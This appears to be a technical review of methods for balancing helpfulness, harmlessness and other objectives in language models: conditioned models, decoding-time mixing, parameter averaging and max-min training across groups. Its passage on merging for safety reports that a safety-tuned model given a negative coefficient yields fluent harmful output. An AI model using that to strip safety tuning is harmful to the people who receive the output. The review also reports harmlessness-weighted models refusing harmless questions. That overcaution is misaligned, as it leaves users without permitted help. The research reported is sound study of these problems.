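### How well the model follows the weights

He and colleagues measured control with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely. They ranked the models by how far their average rewards leaned towards one objective and compared this ranking with the order of the weights. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, and RiC scored 0.78 and 0.91.

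A score of 1.00 shows that the model moves in the right direction, but not that it moves smoothly. A model that barely changed between weights of 0 and 0.6 and then jumped would also score 1.00 if the order was right. An optimal model may not move smoothly either, because the exact optimum can jump, as it did between weights of 0.6 and 0.8 in the three-response example. MOC's reward targets encourage more even spacing, whereas MAESTRO trains on the plain weighted sum.

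In one example from MAESTRO, the model was asked which animals someone could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and others. With equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

On the Anthropic data, when harmlessness had most of the weight, the models refused even harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while a second reward model, which Lee and colleagues kept out of training, penalized them. A conditioned model can follow the weights faithfully and still inherit the faults of its reward models. RiC's scores dropped the most under the new reward models, and its front fell far behind the others.

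He and colleagues also tested MOC on four random sets of weights not used in training, and Kendall's tau was 1.00 for each set on both pairs of objectives. This is a fairly easy test, because every weight is within 0.05 of one of the eleven training weights. It supports interpolation between training weights, but is weak evidence about a model trained on few extreme weights. The collapsed fronts under (5, 5) sampling are better evidence about that case, and suggest that conditioned models don't reliably extend to weights that were rare in training.

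A harder test is to change the objectives after training. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the instruction, asking for humour and helpfulness. Its responses covered most of a front between these two objectives, over a range four to five times as wide as the model covered with the same instructions before preference training. The model had evidently learned something general about following stated percentages.

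### Mixing the scores of single-objective models

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), needs only one tuned model for each objective. The idea follows from the closed form of RLHF. If π₁ and π₂ are the best models for r₁ and r₂ with the same reference model and the same β, then for weights that sum to one,

π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β)

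The right-hand side is the best model for the weighted sum, up to rescaling. So multiplying the two models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, gives the same result as training on the weighted sum.

For example, with the same three responses and β = 1, the helpfulness model gives the harmful answer, the careful answer and the refusal probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The harmlessness model gives them 0.006, 0.118 and 0.876. Combining the two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.301, 0.367 and 0.332, the same probabilities that training on that weighted sum would give.

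A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, so MOD applies the same rule one token at a time. It runs every model on the text so far, takes the weighted average of their log-probabilities for each possible next token, converts the averages into probabilities that sum to one, and samples a token. This only approximates the rule for whole responses, because it doesn't account for what comes after each token.

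Suppose a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model each open a reply with "Sure" half the time and "Partly" half the time. After "Sure", the helpfulness model gives full instructions 99% of the time and a warning 1% of the time, and the harmlessness model does the reverse. After "Partly", both give the same careful answer. With equal weights, combining the models' probabilities for whole responses gives the careful answer about 83% of the time, because each continuation of "Sure" is very unlikely under one of the models. Combining them one token at a time gives "Sure" half the time, because both models assign it that probability, and either continuation is then very unlikely under one of the models.

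The MOD paper acknowledges that working token by token may lower quality, and that its analysis ignores the errors of real networks. The models it combines must also share a vocabulary. For two objectives, MOD needs two models in memory and twice the computation for every token, whereas a conditioned model runs once per token and needs only a slightly longer prompt. MOD lets a developer add an objective without retraining the other models, which is useful when objectives change often. Lee and colleagues didn't test MOD, so their results don't show how much quality it loses.

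### LARA: decoding under a cost budget

MOD chooses a balance by weights. LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, chooses it by a cost budget b and doesn't change the language model at all. It works in three steps:

1. The reference model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and a reward model and a cost model score them.
2. A binary search finds the λ at which the estimated average cost equals b, using the slope of the dual function.
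3. For each new prompt, the model writes 20 responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc. This procedure is called Best-of-N, here with N = 20.

Changing the budget takes a new search over the stored scores, which takes seconds, and no training.

Chittepu and colleagues say that the calibrated λ corresponds directly to the constrained optimum for Best-of-N, but this is only approximately right. The optimum is to choose a response at random, with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), while Best-of-N always picks the top one. The two agree only as β approaches zero. Sampling from the 20 responses with those probabilities would be closer to the theory.

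LARA can also adjust the probability of each token, using r − λc to score partial responses. Exact token-level guidance would require averaging over every possible completion, so λ is only a heuristic here. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B, all three token-level methods produced less helpful responses than the unguided reference model. The best of them used networks trained to predict the final reward and cost from a partial response.

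The price of these methods depends on how much the model has to generate and score.

| Method | Networks to train for two goals | Computation per token of the final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned model | One language model | One pass |
| MOD | Two language models | Two passes |
| LARA with Best-of-20 | Reward and cost models | Twenty passes, plus scoring 20 complete responses with each model |
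| LARA with value networks | Two networks that score partial responses | About three passes |

For a 300-token reply, Best-of-20 generates about 6,000 tokens. The model can generate the responses in parallel, so a user may not wait much longer, but the developer pays for all of them. With heavy use, training a model once would soon be cheaper.

### Whether the budget holds on new prompts

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated on BeaverTails training prompts and tested on the dataset's test prompts. λ landed where it should, since smaller values broke the budget and larger ones gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. They also tried a range of budgets with Llama-3.2-3B:

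| Budget b | λ | Average cost with Best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | cannot be met |

The average cost stayed within every budget that could be met. But going from no penalty to an extreme one changed the average cost by only about one point, because LARA can only choose among responses that the reference model writes. If the reference model answers a dangerous prompt safely 5% of the time, all 20 responses are unsafe about 36% of the time, and no value of λ can help in those cases.

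The tests give less assurance that a cost budget will hold when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose that at the chosen λ, dangerous prompts have an average cost of 1 and ordinary prompts −4.5. The overall average is −3.95 if 10% of prompts are dangerous and −2.85 if 30% are. A budget of −3.9 would be met in the first case and exceeded by 1.05 in the second.

To guard against an unlucky sample, the researchers redrew the calibration set 10,000 times from its own prompts, solved for λ each time, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. This took about two minutes. It can't protect against a change in what users ask, because every redraw uses the same 2,000 prompts.

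The paper also proves a bound on the error in λ, but it is far too loose to help. If rewards, costs and λ all stay between −1 and 1 and β = 1, it takes about 240 million responses per prompt to reduce one term of the bound to 0.1. The evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

In those experiments, with Llama-3.2-3B and 1,024 test prompts, Best-of-20 at the calibrated λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to the unified Beaver reward and cost models. Safe RLHF did better overall. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, changing λ from 0 to 2 barely changed either score. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That is plausible, but λ may instead have a large effect on cost-model scores and only a small one on the harm that readers would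 notice. Only human ratings could show which explanation is right.

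## Averaging the parameters of models tuned for single objectives

Multi-objective decoding (MOD) runs every tuned model for each token it generates. Weight interpolation instead averages the models' parameters once, before generation, producing a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

### One tuned copy for each objective

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, describe a procedure with three steps:

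1. Take one instruction-following model and make a copy for each objective. Tune each copy with RLHF on the reward for its own objective.
2. Average the copies' parameters with coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on, which sum to 1. Try many sets of coefficients, score each averaged network on held-out prompts, and keep the one that best fits the balance the user wants.
3. Run the chosen average like any other model.

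Let θ₀ stand for the parameters of the shared starting model, and θ₁ and θ₂ for those of two tuned copies. The average is

θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ = θ₀ + a₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + a₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

The second form shows that averaging applies each copy's changes at reduced strength. If tuning for helpfulness moves one parameter from 0.50 to 0.60 and tuning for harmlessness moves it from 0.50 to 0.48, averaging with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.564.

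Averaging parameters requires one training run per objective instead of one per desired balance of objectives. Two objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 have 11 possible balances, so averaging takes 2 runs instead of 11. Five objectives with weights in steps of 0.2 have 126 balances, so averaging takes 5 runs instead of 126. The developer still has to generate and score responses for each candidate average, but this takes far less computation than training.

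### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging the parameters of two good networks can easily produce a bad one, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Suppose a tiny network outputs the product of two parameters, u · v. The settings u = v = 2 and u = v = −2 both give 4, but their average, u = v = 0, gives 0.

Averaging works much better when both networks start with the same parameters. Suppose both start at u = v = 2, and tuning raises u to 2.2 in one and v to 2.2 in the other. Each tuned network outputs 4.4, and their average, u = v = 2.1, outputs 4.41.

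Two networks have linear mode connectivity when performance doesn't drop along the straight line between their parameters. The term comes from Frankle and colleagues' *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), according to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023). Frankle and colleagues found that large vision networks have this property if they share the first epochs of training, according to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022).

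Rame and colleagues extend the idea to several rewards. If R(θ) is the average reward of the network with parameters θ, their condition is that, for every reward,

R(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂) ≥ a₁R(θ₁) + a₂R(θ₂)

This condition is weak, because a developer could reach the right-hand side without averaging parameters, by sending each request to the first copy with probability a₁ and to the second with probability a₂. A merged network that fails the condition is therefore worse on that reward than a random choice between the copies. Rame and colleagues also propose a stronger hypothesis, that the averaged models trace out the whole Pareto front.

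Connectivity requires the copies to start from the same pretrained model and stay fairly close to each other during tuning. It fails between networks trained separately from scratch. When the copies are close, a network's output is roughly linear in its parameters, so averaging the parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging the outputs. The error grows with the square of the distance between the copies. In the u · v example, the error is 0.01 when tuning changes each parameter by 0.2, and 1 when tuning changes it by 2.

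For a language model, the relevant outputs are the logits, the scores that the network converts into token probabilities. MOD averages the logits, so merging parameters approximates MOD with less computation. The two methods are identical if the copies differ only in a final linear layer.

### Rewarded Soups

Rame and colleagues tested their method, Rewarded Soups, on LLaMA-7B, first fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions and then tuned with PPO and low-rank adapters. In the summarization tasks, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. They compared Rewarded Soups with separate models, each trained on a different weighted sum of the two rewards.

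The researchers measured each front by the area between it and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. On news articles, Rewarded Soups scored 0.367 and weighted-reward training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Merging was about 8% worse on news articles and 1% better on Reddit posts, and required only two training runs.

Rame and colleagues also merged networks for other kinds of tasks. For image captions, with two measures of word overlap as rewards, merging and weighted-reward training both scored 0.140. For an image generator with 2.2 billion parameters, with two models of aesthetic taste as rewards, merging produced a better front than weighted-reward training. Moving 10% or 20% of the way from the first tuned copy to the second improved the score on the first copy's own reward. They suggest that averaging sometimes does better because it also smooths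 out random variation in training. In a simulated walking task, training on equally weighted rewards did slightly better than merging.

These results provide little evidence about how merging handles strongly opposed goals. In the question-answering, movie-review and assistant tasks, the reward models all scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in their design. None of the language tasks tested a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Rame and colleagues found that merging had a larger advantage over weighted-reward training when the rewards were similar. Merging did worse than weighted-reward training on one pair of captioning rewards that included METEOR, and results got worse when they added an image reward that conflicted with image quality. They acknowledge that fully antagonistic rewards would probably give poor results, since tuning would push the copies of the model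 further apart.

Long training could also move the copies' parameters apart. Rame and colleagues doubled the number of epochs for news summaries and captions, and the fronts remained good. This result is reassuring for moderately long runs, but the summarization runs originally lasted only two epochs.

### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, merged models to combine personal preferences. They chose three pairs of opposite preferences: answers a schoolchild could follow or answers only a PhD student could follow, short or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. A user picks one from each pair, which gives eight combinations.

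The team trained reward models on GPT-4's comparisons of responses for each preference. They then tuned six copies of Tulu-7B, one for each preference, and averaged the parameters of the three that matched a user's choices. The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's three preferences stated in its prompt.

The table shows how often each method won when GPT-4 or crowdworkers judged which response fitted the user's preferences better, ignoring ties. The first two columns are averages over comparisons with all the other methods in the study.

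| Judge | Personalized Soups | Conditioned model | Soups against the conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.23% | 52.49% | 53.04% |
| Crowdworkers | 55.29% | 58.70% | 43.79% |

The crowdworkers' verdict deserves more weight, because GPT-4, the other judge, had also supplied the training labels. The evaluation used only 50 prompts for each combination, and the team had used the same 50 prompts to decide which version of each model to keep. Still, according to both judges, the merged models did better than an untuned model prompted for the same preferences.

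Merging has a clearer advantage when users want new styles. Jang and colleagues added "sassy" and "sarcastic", bringing the number of combinations to 16. They had to retrain the conditioned model on all 16, but merging needed only two more tuned copies. GPT-4 then preferred the merged models 59.06% of the time. However, personalization involved a trade-off with general quality. When GPT-4 judged only which response was generally better, ordinary RLHF won most often, and the merged models did about as well as the model before tuning.

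### When no average is the best model

Even if every copy is perfect for its own objective, the best model for a weighted sum may not be any average of the copies. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* proves this with an example that has three responses and three objectives. Each objective gives one response a reward of 1 and the others 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 1.

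A small two-layer network can represent the best model for each objective exactly. In each tuned copy, the logit of the rewarded response is the product of two parameters, both equal to 1. Averaging multiplies both parameters by the copy's coefficient, so the logit becomes that coefficient squared.

Suppose the objective weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The best model has logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which give probabilities of 0.230, 0.321 and 0.448. Averaging the parameters with these weights as coefficients gives logits of 0, 1/9 and 4/9, and probabilities of 0.272, 0.304 and 0.424. Other averaging coefficients can't match the best model's probabilities either. Adding a constant t to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the squared coefficients would have to equal t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3. The coefficients would then sum to at least 1.39, but they must sum to 1.

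The loss in this example is small, since the averaged model still gets about 87% of the best model's improvement over the reference model, measured as weighted reward minus the KL penalty. The proof shows that merging is not guaranteed to be optimal, but it doesn't show how much merging loses in a large network.

A second case relies on a symmetry inside the network. Language models relate tokens through the product of two matrices, Q and K, so reversing the signs of both doesn't change the output. But averaging the reversed matrices with the originals cancels them out, as with u = v = 2 and u = v = −2. The researchers tuned two T5 models, one for relevance and one for factual accuracy, and merging them worked about as well as MOD. After they reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model, merging did noticeably worse. Ordinary tuning from a shared start is very unlikely to reverse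 the signs of whole matrices, so this experiment mostly illustrates why the shared start matters.

### Why the coefficients are hard to interpret

The best coefficient for a model can differ from the weight given to its objective, so a coefficient of 0.5 on the copy tuned for harmlessness doesn't mean that harmlessness counts for half. Rame and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each reward falls with the square of the distance from its own best parameters. If the objective weights are w₁ and w₂, and the rewards fall at rates h₁ and h₂, the best coefficients are proportional to w₁h₁ and w₂h₂. With equal weights and a second reward that falls four times as fast as the first, the best coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8.

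In a real network, the rates also differ from parameter to parameter, so no single pair of coefficients is ideal for all of them. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss under simplifying assumptions. Suppose each copy has the same lead over the other on its own objective, and the objectives have equal weights. If the rates for the two rewards differ by at most a factor of 2 at every parameter, the loss is at most about 3% of that lead. For a factor of 10, the limit is about 17%.

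In their captioning experiment, using the objective weights as coefficients came close to the best result. The MOD experiments were less encouraging. The researchers used PPO to tune three copies of a Llama-2-7B model, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and combined them with equal weights. The middle row of the table averages the three copies' own scores, which is the expected result of choosing a copy at random for each request.

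| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Random choice of copy | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Averaging the three copies with equal coefficients produced a model that leaned towards helpfulness. It did worse on harmlessness and humour than choosing between the copies at random, so the copies don't satisfy the connectivity condition.

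MOD's 12.8% advantage over merging, which the paper highlights, comes from this balance. Merging had a higher weighted score than MOD in three of the ten balances the researchers tried, including the two with the most weight on helpfulness. It also beat picking a copy at random in seven of the ten, but the developer has to test each average to know what it will do.

Merging poorly trained copies also works badly in some settings. The researchers tuned one copy of Mistral-7B for each of helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped training early. With the usual KL penalty, the merged model averaged 57.78 over five quality scores, while the single-objective models averaged between 57.02 and 58.95. With each of two alternative penalties, the merged model scored lower than all three single-objective models. In the worse case, it scored 51.71 and the weakest single-objective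 model scored 54.42.

### Tests from 2026

Recent studies use merging mainly as a baseline. In the MOC study, Rewarded Soups performed somewhat worse than separately trained models on both pairs of objectives.

In Bone Soups, each copy trains on an uneven mixture of the rewards instead of a single reward, and the merging coefficients are adjusted to compensate. For example, suppose one copy trains on weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other on 0.2 and 0.8. If the relationship between weights and coefficients were linear, a balance of 0.7 and 0.3 would take coefficients of 0.83 and 0.17. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, Bone Soups beat Rewarded Soups, most clearly for humour and helpfulness.

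Their own conditioned model, MAESTRO, did better than both with less than half the training computation of the least compute-intensive alternative, which weakens the main argument for merging. If a developer knows all the objectives in advance, training one conditioned model now looks better. Merging is still attractive when new objectives keep arriving, or when separate groups want to tune their own copies without sharing data.

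The language models in all of these experiments had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Rame and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that larger networks merge better because the changes from separate tuning runs interfere less. Merging may therefore work better in today's much larger models, but this remains a conjecture for copies tuned on conflicting preferences.

### Merging to adjust safety

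Fine-tuning a safe chat model on a new task can weaken its refusals, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. One remedy is to average the fine-tuned model with the original. The two share a start by construction, because one began as a copy of the other. With coefficient a on the original model,

θ = θ(safe) + (1 − a) · (θ(task) − θ(safe))

Averaging therefore only shrinks the change that fine-tuning made. At a = 0.3, 70% of the change remains, including the new skill and the damage to safety. The method helps only if refusals recover faster than the skill fades, so a developer has to measure both at several values of a.

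A more selective approach isolates the effect of safety tuning by subtracting a model's parameters before the tuning from its parameters afterwards. Adding a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model should restore safety and leave more of the new skill intact. Rame and colleagues report that a similar subtraction can remove an unwanted behaviour. But adding or subtracting differences can take the parameters outside the region between the trained models, where connectivity no longer gives a reason to expect good performance.

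The MOD paper combined an Alpaca-7B model tuned for helpfulness with another tuned for safety, giving the safety model a negative coefficient to see whether the combination would become harmful. With coefficients of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, the merged network still wrote fluent text, but with 3 and −2 it repeated a single word. MOD produced fluent and increasingly harmful answers up to 5 and −4, so anyone who has both models can use the safety-tuned one to make a harmful assistant.

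P-SACPO, a variant of the two-step DPO method SACPO, sets the balance between helpfulness and safety by ordinary parameter averaging. In Kim and colleagues' SafeDPO study, the two methods performed almost equally, with results that differed by three harmless prompts and three harmful ones.

Merging can also preserve a cost budget. If connectivity holds for the negative of the cost, the merged model's average cost is no higher than the weighted average of the copies' costs, so it meets any budget that all the copies meet. For example, if two copies have average costs of −1 and −0.2, an equal merge has an average cost of at most −0.6, which is within a budget of zero. This isn't guaranteed in practice, because harmlessness was one of the two rewards that fell below the weighted average in the three-objective experiment.

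### Averaging reward models

Developers can also average reward models, either by combining their scores or by merging their parameters. They usually do this with several reward models that measure the same quality, so that their errors partly cancel. They then train one language model on the combined score. Coste and colleagues' reward-model ensembles, which helped prevent overoptimization, are an example.

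Averaging the scores of several reward models changes the training signal, whereas Rewarded Soups combines language models that have already finished training. If the reward models measure different objectives, the average is a weighted sum of those objectives, and changing the balance between them requires training again. An average can also hide a serious failure on one objective. A response that scores 4, 4 and −2 has the same average as one that scores 2 on all three objectives.

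## Max-min training across groups and reward models

A model can have a high average score even if it serves a minority of annotators badly or does poorly on one objective. Max-min training instead raises the score from whichever group or reward model currently rates the model lowest.

### Why pooled labels follow the majority

Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Suppose 90% of the annotators belong to group 1 and 10% to group 2, and the groups' true scores for three responses are as follows.

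| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, group 1 prefers A to B 73% of the time and group 2 prefers A 27% of the time. The pooled labels therefore favour A 68% of the time. A single reward model fits them with a score gap of 0.78 between A and B, and also ranks A above C by about 0.30. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, the best fit to pooled labels reproduces the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this weighting an implicit aggregation rule, because it depends on which annotators the developer happened to hire.

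Pooling labels, like the combined DPO loss that Zhou and colleagues tested, averages preference probabilities instead of scores. If group 2 scored A 10 points below B instead of 1, the pooled labels would still favour A 66% of the time, although the weighted average of the true scores would be 0.1 higher for B. So pooling can fail even when the only goal is the highest average score.

Max-min picks C, since A and B each leave one group with a score of 0. Without C, it would pick A and B half the time each, so both groups would average 0.5, but every user would get their less preferred answer half the time.

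### Group weights as multipliers

One can write the max-min objective as a constrained problem with an extra variable t, the score that every group must reach:

maximize t − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[r_g] ≥ t for every group g

Give each group's constraint a multiplier λ_g. The part of the Lagrangian without the KL penalty is

t + Σ λ_g · (E[r_g] − t) = t · (1 − Σ λ_g) + Σ λ_g · E[r_g]

Since t can be any number, this has a finite maximum only if the multipliers add up to 1. The terms in t then cancel and leave a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. The multipliers are the weights in an ordinary scalarization, except that an adversary chooses them to minimize the sum, so weight moves to the group with the lowest reward.

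With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the best model for each set of weights in the example is:

| Weights on groups 1 and 2 | A | B | C | Group 1's average | Group 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.721 | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A common rule for the adversary multiplies each group's weight by exp(−η · the group's average score), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the weights start at 0.9 and 0.1, η = 1, and the first group's average score is 0.93 higher, one update gives about 0.78 and 0.22. The weights stop changing when the two averages are equal. As with a cost budget, the model and the weights can oscillate if the steps are too large.

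### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. They measure disagreement between two groups by the total variation distance T, the largest difference between the probabilities that the groups assign to the same event. With two groups, the parameters of the pooled reward model differ from a group's own parameters by at least

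T · (1 − s) / (4D)

where s is the group's share of the labels and D limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. In the example, the guaranteed error is nine times as large for the 10% group as for the 90% group. A second bound carries the error over to the language model, which falls short of a model tuned for that group alone.

This result is a weaker criticism of RLHF than its name suggests, because when groups disagree, any shared model serves at least one group worse than a separate model could. Response C also leaves each group 0.4 below its favourite. Max-min training can't remove this shortfall, but it can prevent nearly all of it from falling on one group.

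The method needs a reward model for each group, and developers often don't know who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups with expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.

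Suppose someone has made ten choices, and one reward model gives each a probability of 0.7 while another gives each 0.4. The ten choices together are about 270 times as likely under the first model, so the person can clearly be assigned to it. With a single choice, the ratio would be only 1.75. The procedure therefore needs several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them.

Each training iteration then estimates the current model's average reward for every group, finds the lowest, and runs a PPO step on that group's reward model with the usual KL penalty. This is the most abrupt form of the adversary because it puts all the weight on one group at a time.

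In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. The two preferences are compatible, though, so a single review could satisfy both groups.

In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated annotators with the pairs of opposite preferences from *Personalized Soups*. On one pair, with equal groups, a pooled reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the pooled model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Expectation-maximization assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds. This task was fairly easy because the 60 training annotators formed two equal groups, and the researchers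 set the number of groups to two in advance.

The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the untuned Tulu2-7B when judging by the tastes of the first and second group in each pair.

| Method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
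| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the ten-to-one model by 10 to 15 points for the smaller group. But its reward models were apparently trained on equal groups, so the middle row is a fairer comparison. Its lead over that row was 2 to 8 points for the second group and less than 2 for the first. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 7 points, so these smaller leads could be due to chance.

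### When the worst-off group is small

A minority's reward model has to learn from the minority's own comparisons. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from one group, its reward model has 100 examples and an estimation error about ten times what the full dataset would give. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF with small minorities and proposed that all groups share a layer of the reward model. This layer learns common traits from everyone's data, and each group has only its own set of weights on those traits.

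Two tests used simulated groups. On film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority cared 70% about positive sentiment and 30% about length. On school mathematics, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. For the remaining 80%, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed step-by-step reasoning. The scores below are the minority's.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared layer |
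|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Training on the true scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The shared layer helped most when the minority was very small. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better than the shared layer when the minority was 15% of the data, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared traits only restricted its reward model. MaxMin-RLHF also did better on mathematics when the minority was 1% of the data than when it was 5%, so results probably vary between training runs by much more than the reported margins of 0.002 to 0.004.

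### Group robust preference optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to DPO in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They add the group's name or description to each prompt, compute a separate DPO loss for each group, and train the model to lower the highest of these losses. Their abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated algorithm.

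Each step draws a preference pair from the whole dataset. If the pair comes from group g, which supplied N_g of the N pairs, the algorithm updates that group's weight by

λ_g(new) = λ_g · exp(η · loss · N / N_g)

and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a DPO step on the pair, multiplied by λ_g · N / N_g. The factor N / N_g makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws pairs from small groups. Because the updates multiply, the weights depend on each group's accumulated loss. If two groups start with equal weights and average losses of 0.9 and 0.5, then with η = 0.1 the first group has 88% of the weight after the equivalent of 50 rounds.

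When the prompt identifies the group, the model can answer each group differently. In the earlier example, group 1 could get A and group 2 could get B, and both would score 1. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the usual closed form, applied to each group's own reward, also solves the robust problem, so the adversary makes no difference in the ideal case. The adversary matters when the data or the network is limited and some groups are harder to learn than others. The method therefore corrects uneven learning, but it doesn't determine how to serve people who disagree and must share one answer.

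In simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs, the method had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary DPO and a version that weighted pairs only by group size. Weighting by size can't help when the groups are equally large but one is harder to learn.

The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B and multiple-choice surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response to each question was the most common answer in that country. Over five seeds, the robust method improved the loss and accuracy of the worst-performing group and narrowed the gap between groups. The second and fifth groups started out worst. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan, whose datasets were among the three largest, so small samples don't explain their poor start.

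Using the most common answer also meant that the method protected countries but not minorities within them. Ramesh and colleagues say the method offers little advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

### The worst case over an ensemble

Reward-model ensembles use the same max-min objective for a different problem. Coste et al. trained five reward models on the same comparisons and gave each response the lowest of its five scores. The models all estimate the same preference, so an unusual score is probably an error, whereas in training across groups, a minority's unusual score reflects what its members want.

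MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's scores over many responses and then takes the lowest average, while the ensemble takes the lowest score for each response. In the example without C, an ensemble would give both A and B a score of 0, so a mix of the two would also average 0.

Coste et al. also tried subtracting a multiple of the variance among the five scores from their mean. If three reward models score a response 4, 4 and −2, the mean is 2 and the variance is 8. With a weight of 0.1 on the variance, the response gets 1.2, whereas taking the minimum gives −2.

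They followed Gao and colleagues' setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, and much smaller proxy reward models for most experiments. They also reversed 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among annotators.

Both conservative methods avoided overoptimization when the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses and returned the one with the highest proxy score. A plain average of the five scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 75% with noisy labels and up to about 30% with clean ones.

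With PPO, the conservative methods reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced quality. Four or five reward models worked clearly better than three.

The five reward models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of their final layer. Taking the minimum protects against an error only if at least one model doesn't make it, so mistakes that all five learned from the data would go undetected.

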